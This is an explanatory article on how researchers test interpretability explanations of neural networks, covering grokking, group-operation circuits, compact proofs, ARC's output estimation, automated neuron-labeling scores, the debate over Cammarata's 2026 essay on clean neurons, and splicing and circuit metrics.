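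During the first 1,400 passes, training loss and excluded loss both fell, as one would expect from memorization. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, because the network was replacing memorized answers with the wave algorithm. Test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network removed the rest of the memorized solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute this cleanup to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights and so favors the solution that needs smaller ones. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar rule.

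Most of this is retrodiction, which means deriving from a theory something that has already happened. Calculating either loss requires the five frequencies, which the researchers read off the finished network. But the losses at earlier stages played no part in finding those frequencies, so they count as use-novel evidence in the sense of Zahar and Worrall. They could also have turned out differently, for example if restricted loss had stayed high until the jump. The researchers drew the boundaries of the three phases after looking at the curves, so those boundaries are not use-novel. Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

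The closest thing to a forecast is that, if the algorithm is a general consequence of the task, networks with different random starting weights, more layers or another prime number should also learn it. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results in such networks. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarizes later work by Zhong and colleagues, who named this algorithm the "clock" and showed that networks can also learn a different one, the "pizza", or several algorithms in parallel. A researcher therefore cannot predict from the task alone which of them a new network will use.

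### Two accounts of the same permutation networks

Modular addition is one case of a more general problem, combining the elements of a group. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two of its elements into a third. One element must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) gives two examples, the integers under addition and the permutations of a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and performing any two in sequence always gives one of the 120. A network can learn the table of all 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations just as it learns modular addition.

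In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the wave account to such networks. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group as a matrix, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations, which the sines and cosines describe. On this account, the network turns its two inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer.

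Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and described a process of elimination. For example, one neuron is close to zero when the correct answer is among the 24 permutations that move the first object to the third place. Otherwise, the neuron is active and raises the scores of the other 96 permutations. With enough neurons, each corresponding to a different set, only the correct permutation keeps a high score. Each set is a coset, formed by combining every element of a smaller group with one fixed element.

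*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argues that both accounts describe real properties of the neurons, but that neither explains how the neurons together produce the answer. The matrix account treats the multiplication as a black box, although the network has only ReLUs to multiply with. The coset account is consistent with many different weights, including some that would make the network perform badly, and it omits a bias term that the networks contain.

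Wu, Jaburi and colleagues noticed that the networks also learn a small set of vectors, and that the matrices merely shuffle the vectors within this set. For the permutations of five objects, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of them, b and b′, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. If x and y are the inputs and z is a possible answer, the neurons add up to

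score(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′))

where ρ gives the matrix for a permutation and a is a fixed vector. For the correct z, the permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves everything in place, so the first factor is simply bᵀb′. This product is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but in that case the ReLU is zero. The large products therefore drop out, which leaves the smaller ones, and the minus sign turns their low total into a high score.

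This formula explained a puzzling result of Chughtai, Chan and Nanda. Their networks learned one four-dimensional representation of the permutations much more often than another, although the matrices have the same size. The smallest set of shuffled vectors has 5 members for the common representation, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons, while the rare one has a smallest set of 10 and needs 100 neurons. Across all the representations, the order of how often the networks learned them follows the size of these sets rather than the size of the matrices.

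### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues compared the three accounts using the compact proofs mentioned in the previous section. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). One writes a program, called a verifier, that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so the verifier assumes the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover. With a bad explanation, the guaranteed accuracy is still valid but too low to be useful.

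Without an explanation of the network, a verifier has two trivial options. It can guarantee an accuracy of at least zero without any computation, or it can run the network on every possible input and report the exact accuracy. With a good explanation, it can guarantee a figure close to the exact accuracy using much less computation than running every input.

Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The researchers wrote 102 verifiers that rely on this account to different degrees. Averages over the 151 networks for four of them are as follows:

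| What the verifier uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (runs all 16.8 million sequences) | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| The network's division into separate paths | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| The account of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, with cruder handling of errors | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second verifier saves the most computation. It uses a proof that if one of these networks is correct on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the more varied sequences built from them. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third verifier reduces the computation by another factor of 16, but it relies on an explanation of the networks that is only approximately true, and the guaranteed accuracy drops to 70 percent even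 though the networks are almost never wrong.

Some verifiers treat the attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Their guarantees tended to be better for networks in which this was closer to true, and Gross and colleagues take this as a sign that the method measures faithfulness. But even for the verifier with the clearest trend, the relationship explains only about 41 percent of the variation in the guarantee.

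The method clearly favored the account by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues when applied to 100 networks trained on the permutations of five objects. In their formula, the inputs and the possible answer appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so an idealized network that follows it exactly and is correct on one pair of inputs is correct on all 14,400. Their verifier runs the idealized network once and then calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying every input. A verifier based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any network, and the matrix account led to no useful guarantee.

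However, the new account also guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, and the average guarantee over all 100 was 50.4 percent. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not follow the formula. In some, the vector a was not fixed, and in others, some pairs of vectors were missing. Among the 55 networks without these defects, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent. The neurons in all 100 networks had the properties that the two older accounts describe, so a researcher who checked only for those properties would have believed they understood every network.

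The older evidence for the coset account had a similar weakness. Stander and colleagues supported the account with interventions on their networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it. The interventions therefore failed the comparison with a null model, or something close to one. Proofs have the opposite weakness, because they can fail to support a decent explanation. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless guarantee may only mean that someone translated a decent explanation into a program that gives a needlessly loose bound.

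### Curve detectors with weights set by hand

These networks were all built to be studied, whereas InceptionV1 was built to classify photographs. Its curve detectors, each tuned to one orientation, are among the few parts of a real network whose algorithm researchers have written out and rebuilt. InceptionV1 builds up these detectors over several layers. Each one takes input from detectors of lines and smaller curves in the previous layer, with positive weights for those that lie along the curve it detects and negative weights for those with the opposite orientation.

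In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues reported that setting all the weights of such a circuit by hand, following this recipe and without any training, produces neurons that behave much like the originals. This is a good test of whether the recipe is complete, because the weights can't be set from a vague description such as "combines edges into curves". The builder also has to know which edges the neuron combines, at which positions and how strongly.

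A working copy doesn't prove that the original works the same way, since networks can learn either the clock or the pizza algorithm for addition. The evidence here is stronger than matching responses alone, because the researchers took the algorithm from the trained weights and could compare the two sets of weights directly. But curves are an unusually easy case. A person can draw a curve at any angle and radius and knows in advance what its detector should do, and the same algorithm can be rotated to work for every orientation. There is no comparable way to write down the weights for a feature such as "Texas".

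### Estimating outputs without running the network

Gross and colleagues explain attention using a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation to the whole product has only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless, and this problem gets worse as networks grow. Unrelated errors mostly cancel in practice, but one cannot assume this in a proof. The researchers suggested giving up certainty and seeking estimates that hold in typical cases.

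The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has pursued such estimates. *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out its aim of learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. Its researchers conjecture that this is always possible. *Low probability estimation*, a page that accompanies a talk on this work, states that any quantity one can estimate by sampling "should be estimable at least as well" by an algorithm that exploits the network's structure. The page presents this as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

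Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed how to estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. Their networks consist only of MLP layers with random weights, and the average is over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. They calculate how each layer changes the distribution of activations. This is simple for a single neuron. If the total that reaches a ReLU is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the average activation is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

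In later layers, the distribution is no longer exactly normal, so the method also tracks how activations vary together and further corrections, called cumulants, up to a chosen order K. In networks n neurons wide, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. With equal compute, in networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling at the highest order tested.

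The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues changed the last layer so that its average output equaled the probability that a number exceeded 3. With the compute needed to run about 5,700 samples, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent. An event that rare would almost certainly not occur in 5,700 samples, so sampling would put its probability at zero. The Center cares about the problem because a dangerous behavior may be too rare to show up in any test.

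These estimates beat a strong baseline and could easily have failed, but they don't explain features. The method doesn't label anything, and it applies to random networks, which serve as null models elsewhere in interpretability. The calculation assumes that the weights are independent of one another, which is no longer true in trained networks. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the network stops being random as soon as it learns. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and describes the step to trained networks as probably much harder.

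An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), tested estimation methods on small trained transformers. Methods based on internal activations did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, did best.

The Center has since opened the problem to others through a contest run with the platform AIcrowd. Entrants receive the weights of a random network and have to predict the average activation of its neurons "more accurately than running it on a comparable number of sampled inputs". The second phase, open until 17 October 2026, uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and the computing budget is enough to run each network about 65,000 times. The ultimate goal is to make such predictions for trained networks, which the contest announcement calls challenging "even for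 tiny models".

### What the solved cases have in common

The most obvious thing these networks share is small size, but even a small network can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, released by the Alignment Research Center, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. According to a summary by 4o4 AI, the largest one that the Center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The release says that the field is not close to fully understanding the rest. The Center's standard for full understanding is demanding, but the contrast with the modular addition network is still striking, because that network's algorithm has been written out even though it has over a hundred times as many weights as the largest network in the collection.

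The task probably explains the difference. Modular addition is so symmetrical that a single formula with different frequencies covers hundreds of neurons. Mathematicians had already worked out the theory of such symmetries, so Nanda and colleagues could recognize the trigonometric identities. Researchers also know the correct answer to every question, which a verifier needs to guarantee anything about accuracy. For most of what a language model does, nobody has a formula for the right output or a theory that suggests how a network might compute it.

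A complete list of inputs is just as important. There are 12,769 sums, 14,400 pairs of permutations and 16.8 million sequences of four numbers, so a researcher can compare any explanation with the network's behavior on all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Researchers can only test a sample of these, drawn from some population of texts that no formula describes. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list inputs of this kind among their open problems. Studying the small networks also gives researchers no experience in judging whether an explanation that fits the tested inputs will hold on the others, which is the most important question for large networks.

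Finally, an explanation of a large network would have to hold despite many layers of approximation. The transcoder copy by Ameisen and colleagues matched the original on only half of the test prompts. A verifier that assumed the worst case for errors that large would almost certainly guarantee nothing.

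## Predicting when a neuron or feature will activate

Anyone with access to a language model can check a label on text that the labeler never saw. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this check in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, and used the much stronger GPT-4 both to write the labels and to predict activations from them.

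### The simulation test

For each neuron, the researchers first collected text excerpts that strongly activated it. GPT-4 read these excerpts along with the neuron's activation on every token and wrote a short label, such as "the word 'stop'". A separate run of GPT-4 then received only the label and some new excerpts, including some that strongly activated the neuron and some picked at random. It predicted how strongly a neuron with that label would respond to each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers called this step simulation. Finally, they compared the simulated activations with the real ones.

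Their usual score is the correlation between the two lists of numbers. With sᵢ for the simulated activation on token i, aᵢ for the real one, and s̄ and ā for the averages:

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast unrelated to the real activations scores about 0.

Suppose a neuron responds to "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't", and GPT-4 has labeled it "the word 'stop'". On a new sentence of eight tokens, the result might be:

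| | Please | don't | stop | before | the | bus | stop | ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Real | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simulated activations average 2.5 and the real ones average 1. The first "stop" adds 7.5 × 7 = 52.5 to the numerator, the second adds 7.5 × (−1) = −7.5, and the other six tokens add 2.5 each, for a total of 60. The squared deviations sum to 150 and 56, so the score is 60/√(150 × 56), or about 0.65. The square of the score is 0.43, so the simulated activations account for about 43% of the variance in the real ones. Predicting 10 where the real value is 8 does not lower the score, because correlation ignores scale.

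The score also depends on which text the researchers use. If we add three more eight-token sentences that each contain "don't stop" and no other "stop", the score rises to 0.88. The label is as wrong as before, but a smaller share of the text exposes the error. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, calls this weakness a bias toward recall. Recall is the share of a neuron's real activations that the label covers, and precision is the share of the label's positive predictions that are correct. "The word 'stop'" has perfect recall and poor precision, but poor precision lowers the simulation score much only if the test text contains enough other uses of "stop", such as "bus stop". Bills and colleagues had already noticed the problem. Leo Gao, who found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 XL, was the first of them to see that GPT-4's labels tended to be too broad.

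### The 2023 results

Labels for 5,203 of the neurons, or 1.7 percent, explained at least half of the variance in activation, which corresponds to a score of about 0.7. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary that accompanied the paper, reports that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. A neuron that responds to one particular word is easy to label, but a table of its average activation on each word would predict its activation without a label. Bills and colleagues used such lookup tables as a baseline, which helped them find neurons that depend on context, including one for similes.

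A low score can come from the neuron, the label or the simulator. Human labelers did better than GPT-4, and average scores rose with the ability of the model that wrote the labels, so the 1.7 percent figure partly reflects GPT-4's ability to write labels. Scores also improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to its own label, saw how the neuron responded to them, and revised the label. The counterexamples then become part of the data used to fit the label.

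*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same labels more strictly. It treated each label as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others, so a label could fail by being too broad or too narrow. Even the labels with the highest confidence under GPT-4's scoring had high error rates. A label can have a high correlation on one sample of excerpts and still give many wrong yes-or-no predictions on another.

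### Detection scores for SAE latents

Simulation, which predicts a latent's activation on every token, takes a lot of compute when a dictionary has millions of latents. Researchers who label SAE latents therefore often use detection instead, in which a judge model reads the label and a set of passages and predicts which passages activate the latent. In a related test, fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are highlighted, and the judge predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. Both tests require only yes-or-no answers, so they take less compute than simulation and let researchers measure precision and recall separately.

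The scores still depend on the passages that do not activate the latent. Suppose a latent has the same "stop" pattern as the neuron above. The researcher collects 50 passages that activate it, 30 with "don't stop" and 20 with "won't stop", and 50 that don't. If the 50 others are random, perhaps one of them happens to contain "stop". If the researcher picks them to be difficult, all 50 might contain it, as in "bus stop". A judge that applies each label perfectly would then get these results:

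| Label | The other 50 passages | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | random | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| "stop" | all contain "stop" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | either kind | 60% | 100% | 80% |

The broad label looks nearly perfect on random passages and beats the narrow one, but it does no better than chance on difficult passages, where the narrow label beats it.

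Neither set resembles ordinary text, where a latent is inactive nearly all the time. Suppose the latent is active in one passage out of 1,000 and "stop" occurs in one out of 100. On web pages, nine out of ten predictions of activity based on the broad label would be wrong. The 99 percent in the table is accurate for its own sample but is a poor guide to how well the label would predict activity on the text the model processes.

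### Cammarata's audit

Nick Cammarata, who helped start the 2023 project and now works at the startup Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers gave up on neurons too early because they used weak tools and misread their best-known examples. He thinks most apparent mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out to related inputs as training goes on.

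In 2023, he judged only 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. He now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

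A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. GPT-2 XL's neurons hardly ever go far below zero, but many newer models compute a neuron's activation as a product:

activation = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the incoming vector, g and u are weight vectors, and Swish is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The second factor can have either sign, so the same neuron may respond positively to one kind of text and negatively to another. Counting by pole treats the positive and negative responses as separate units, which gives a higher percentage than counting whole neurons would. If 90 percent of poles had a single function and the two poles of a neuron were independent, each pole would have a single function in only 81 percent of neurons.

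Cammarata decided how many jobs a pole has by looking at what activates it and asking whether the cases belong together. He says the answer depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated jobs until he noticed that it often activated just before the word "boat". An automatic tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. When he considered only strong activations in a few small samples, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He does not think a single score matters much, but he put a rough one back into the essay because early readers felt lost without it.

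He gives these percentages without a score for forecasts on held-out text, so they can't be compared with the 1.7 percent. That older figure is the share of labels whose forecasts followed the real activations closely enough, while his are shares of neurons whose activating inputs seem to have something in common. The blogger thezvi admires the essay but also warns, in *I Can See Everything*, that the change from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a like-for-like jump. The 90 percent is also for a different model. The 70 percent is for GPT-2 XL, the same model as the 1.7 percent, and its sample of 500 is large enough to put it within about four percentage points. Better AI tools and a different criterion must therefore explain the gap between 1.7 and 70 percent, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

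Having one meaning may make a neuron easier to describe, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the neuron's activations well. For example, suppose four of 20 tokens fit a neuron's label, and the neuron is active on exactly those four, with strengths 10, 1, 1 and 1. Most people would say it has one meaning. But a simulator that gives all four tokens a 10 and the rest a 0 gets a correlation of only 0.60, below the 2023 threshold, because it misses the differences in strength. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things, on the other hand, might still get a perfect score with a label that lists both.

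### Which images would test the V-shape label

The essay's most famous example is the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues presented in a 2020 paper as responding to a mixture of unrelated things. Cammarata, a coauthor of that paper, later looked again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and decided within a few seconds that the neuron detected V shapes. The outline of a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both come to a point.

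This is accommodation, since he had the images in front of him when he thought of the label. To test the label, one needs new images about which it disagrees with the older description:

| New image | "Cat faces, cat legs and car fronts" | "V shapes" |
|---|---|---|
| Corner of a pool table | Inactive | Active |
| V-shaped flame | Inactive | Active |
| Round, flat-faced cat seen from the front | Active | Inactive |
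| Car with a rounded front | Active | Inactive |
| Snail's shell | Inactive | Inactive |

Hindustan Times reports that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the nose of a bullet train. These images all favor the new label if Cammarata chose them for their V shape before measuring the neuron. If he found them by searching for whatever activates it, they only add to the data used to fit the label. The neuron does not respond to a snail's shell or a dobermann's face, but both descriptions predict this, so neither image helps to choose between them.

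The images in the third and fourth rows would be more informative, since they test whether a cat or a car without the V is enough to activate the neuron. Cat legs are another hard case, because the label has to specify which leg positions form a V, whether an upside-down V counts, and how sharp the angle must be. Rounded shapes reportedly reduce the neuron's activation, so a stricter test could round off a drawn corner in ten small steps until it became a U and predict that the activation falls at every step, a prediction that doesn't follow from the old description.

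According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common. This makes the claim weaker and harder to test. Comparing the neuron's response to a car's front with its response to a plain drawn V of the same angle, size and contrast would show how much the object itself matters. If the car produced three times as much activation as the drawing, "V shapes" would not fully predict the neuron's activation, even if every object that activated it contained a V.

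Cammarata describes a language neuron, in passages that thezvi quotes, that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. He had expected an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words. But the neuron could simply have learned the string "cHJ", without representing what it encodes, because any lowercase word that starts with "pr" begins with "cHJ" when encoded by itself. The word "spring" becomes "c3ByaW5n", which encodes "pr" but doesn't contain "cHJ". One could test this explanation by predicting the neuron's response to a few dozen encoded words of both kinds before running the model.

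Labels need to be tested on new cases because a clever enough labeler can find something in common between almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, invents a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and then explains that Italy produces them all. The example is meant to encourage labelers to look harder, but it also shows why an audit needs a null model. Somebody could mix the top images or passages of several neurons, present each mixture as if it came from one neuron, and count how often the auditor finds a single function for it. If that happened 60 percent of the time, a result of 70 percent for real neurons would mean much less.

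### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (IBTimes UK). He thinks the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata concedes part of this in his remarks about thresholds, but replies in effect that the exact count matters less than why several things share a neuron. That is reasonable for someone studying how networks learn, but a loose definition does more harm when the label is used for prediction, because it is unclear which new cases the label covers.

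Nanda also worries that researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that nothing is missing. In Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Head Topics also reports his view that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits. One answer, from Cammarata's essay, is that each explanation constrains its neighbors, as in a crossword, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about. So far this is a hope about what will happen as researchers explain more neurons.

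Others objected to the scale of the claims. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. His number and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be true, because someone could name every neuron sensibly and still know very little about how the network computes its answers.

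The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata as a coauthor. It concludes that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". AI agents wrote the descriptions, and the researchers evaluated them by detection and simulation, among other tests. They also used input synthesis, in which the inputs are written for the test instead of taken from existing text. Unlike the essay's count of jobs, these methods test forecasts. The researchers also compared neurons with random directions in activation space, to see whether neurons are easier to describe and forecast than arbitrary directions.

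As part of their argument, Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons matter at once in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. In each layer, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, set the others to zero, and left the one always-on expert untouched. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This helps forecasting, because 92 percent of those neurons could be ignored on any given token with little increase in loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains the measurement and repeats it on other models.

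However, these sparsity figures all come from a single model. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed for each token was about 20 times as high. Forecasting what a larger model does on one token therefore means getting many more activations right, even though each neuron is silent more often.

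Two posts by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program support Cammarata's general view by different means. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. This figure describes a neuron's effect on the output, not what activates it.

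Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, comes closer to testing labels. The researchers chose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that most activate them and their contributions to the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. In choosing each neuron, they were in effect predicting that it would be active on harmful passages and inactive on others. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, which suggests that they respond to more than a few specific words, but usually did worse than classifiers the researchers had trained on labeled examples.

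### Good scores on random networks

Predictions of activations can be correct even when the network has learned nothing. To find out how often this happens, researchers replaced the learned weights of Pythia language models of many sizes with random ones, in several ways, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They then labeled and scored the latents automatically, as they would for a trained model. In many settings, the random and trained models had similar average label scores and similar SAE reconstruction scores.

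A random network still turns every token into its own vector, and random layers preserve some of the differences between tokens. An SAE can therefore find a latent that is active only on "stop". The label "the word 'stop'" is true and predicts the latent's activity on new text almost perfectly, but it describes only the presence of the word in the input. The average score still fails the comparison with a null model, even if, as some would say, the SAE has correctly interpreted a very simple computation in which the network passes on the sparse structure of its input.

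Trained models do have latents that clearly come from learning, but an average score over thousands of latents doesn't show whether the SAE has found them, since many single-word latents can produce a high average alone. A more demanding test would use inputs that share a meaning but no words. Both trained and random networks can contain a latent for "stop", but a random network is very unlikely to contain anything like a latent that is active on "don't stop" and also on its French and Japanese translations. Reporting the scores of latents of this second kind separately would make the comparison much more useful.

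### Scores that depend on the pipeline

Even for a trained network, a label's score depends partly on the model that writes the labels, the model that judges them, the prompts for both, the collection of text and the rule for sampling passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a paper from July 2026, reports that such choices dominate the variance in scores. In the invented example of the "stop" latent, changing only the non-activating passages lowered the broad label's accuracy from 99 to 50 percent and reversed the ranking of the two labels.

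If scores differ more between pipelines than between the things being compared, a paper that reports 85 percent for its latents has not shown that they are better than another paper's latents at 75 percent. A fair comparison scores both sets of labels with the same judge on the same passages. Repeating it with a second judge and another sample of passages would help show whether the ranking holds. Similarly, comparing any new simulation scores for neurons with those from 2023 would require running the old and new labels for GPT-2 XL through the same scorer, on excerpts that neither labeler had seen.

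### What the activation leaves out

Suppose that a label passes every one of these tests and forecasts a neuron's activation perfectly on any text. One would still not know what the neuron does to the model's answer. A neuron adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation a. If no later layer reacted to this vector, and ignoring a final rescaling, its effect on the score of a token t would be

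a × (w · uₜ)

where uₜ is the vector the model uses to compute that token's score. A perfect label gives only a.

Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that raises the score of the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron's activations in these contexts are negative, so it adds the reverse of its vector. With invented numbers, if the activation a is −4 and w · uₜ for "John" is −0.5, the neuron raises the score of "John" by 2. This multiplies the odds of "John" against any token the neuron doesn't affect by e², or about 7. A reader could use the description to predict the activation exactly without knowing that it makes "John" more likely.

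Researchers can read w from the weights, but later layers react to it, and their reaction can matter more than the direct effect. OpenAI's 2023 summary gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. Both explanations predict the same activations on every text, so simulation and detection scores cannot distinguish between them. They make different predictions about what the model would write next if someone switched the neuron off at the end of a sentence.

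## Replacing or altering parts of the network

Switching off the neuron that responds to periods would show how it affects the network's prediction of the next word, which a record of its activations cannot show. Researchers test the network itself either by replacing a part with a simplified version and predicting that the network will behave as before, or by altering a part and predicting how the network's behavior will change.

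### Splicing in a reconstruction

The simplest replacement test applies to a whole SAE. While the language model reads ordinary text, the researcher takes the activation h at one layer, puts the SAE's reconstruction ĥ in its place, and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The reconstruction is never exact, so the model gets worse at predicting the next token. The usual score compares this damage with what happens when the researcher sets the activation to zero instead:

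loss recovered = (zeroed loss − spliced loss) / (zeroed loss − original loss)

If the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.2 with the SAE and 8.0 with the layer zeroed, the score is (8.0 − 3.2)/(8.0 − 3.0) = 0.96. This looks nearly perfect mainly because zeroing a layer wrecks the model, so the baseline is very weak. The 0.2 increase in loss can still be serious, since developers use a lot of compute to get improvements of that size. OpenAI's *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (2024) reported that when GPT-4's activations were passed through an SAE, it did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

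Splicing tests whether the dictionary keeps the information that later layers need. The score doesn't depend on the latents' labels, so shuffling them wouldn't change it. To test the labels this way, a researcher would have to predict each latent's activation from its label and splice in the reconstruction built from those predictions.

Errors add up when a researcher replaces many layers at once. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model reproduces the MLP outputs with an average error of about 11.5 percent, using 88 active latents per token. The accumulated error helps explain why the copy matches the original on only half of the test prompts. Another reason may be that the transcoder was trained on the original model's activations. Once it replaces the early layers, the later layers receive slightly wrong inputs, unlike any in its training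 data.

### Scoring a circuit

To test a circuit, the researcher keeps its parts and disables the rest of the network. A standard example is indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. Other scores measure how much of the behavior the circuit preserves. If the full network scores "Mary" 4.0 points above "John", the circuit alone scores it 3.4 points above, and a fully disabled network scores the two names equally, the circuit preserves 3.4/4.0 = 85 percent of the behavior.

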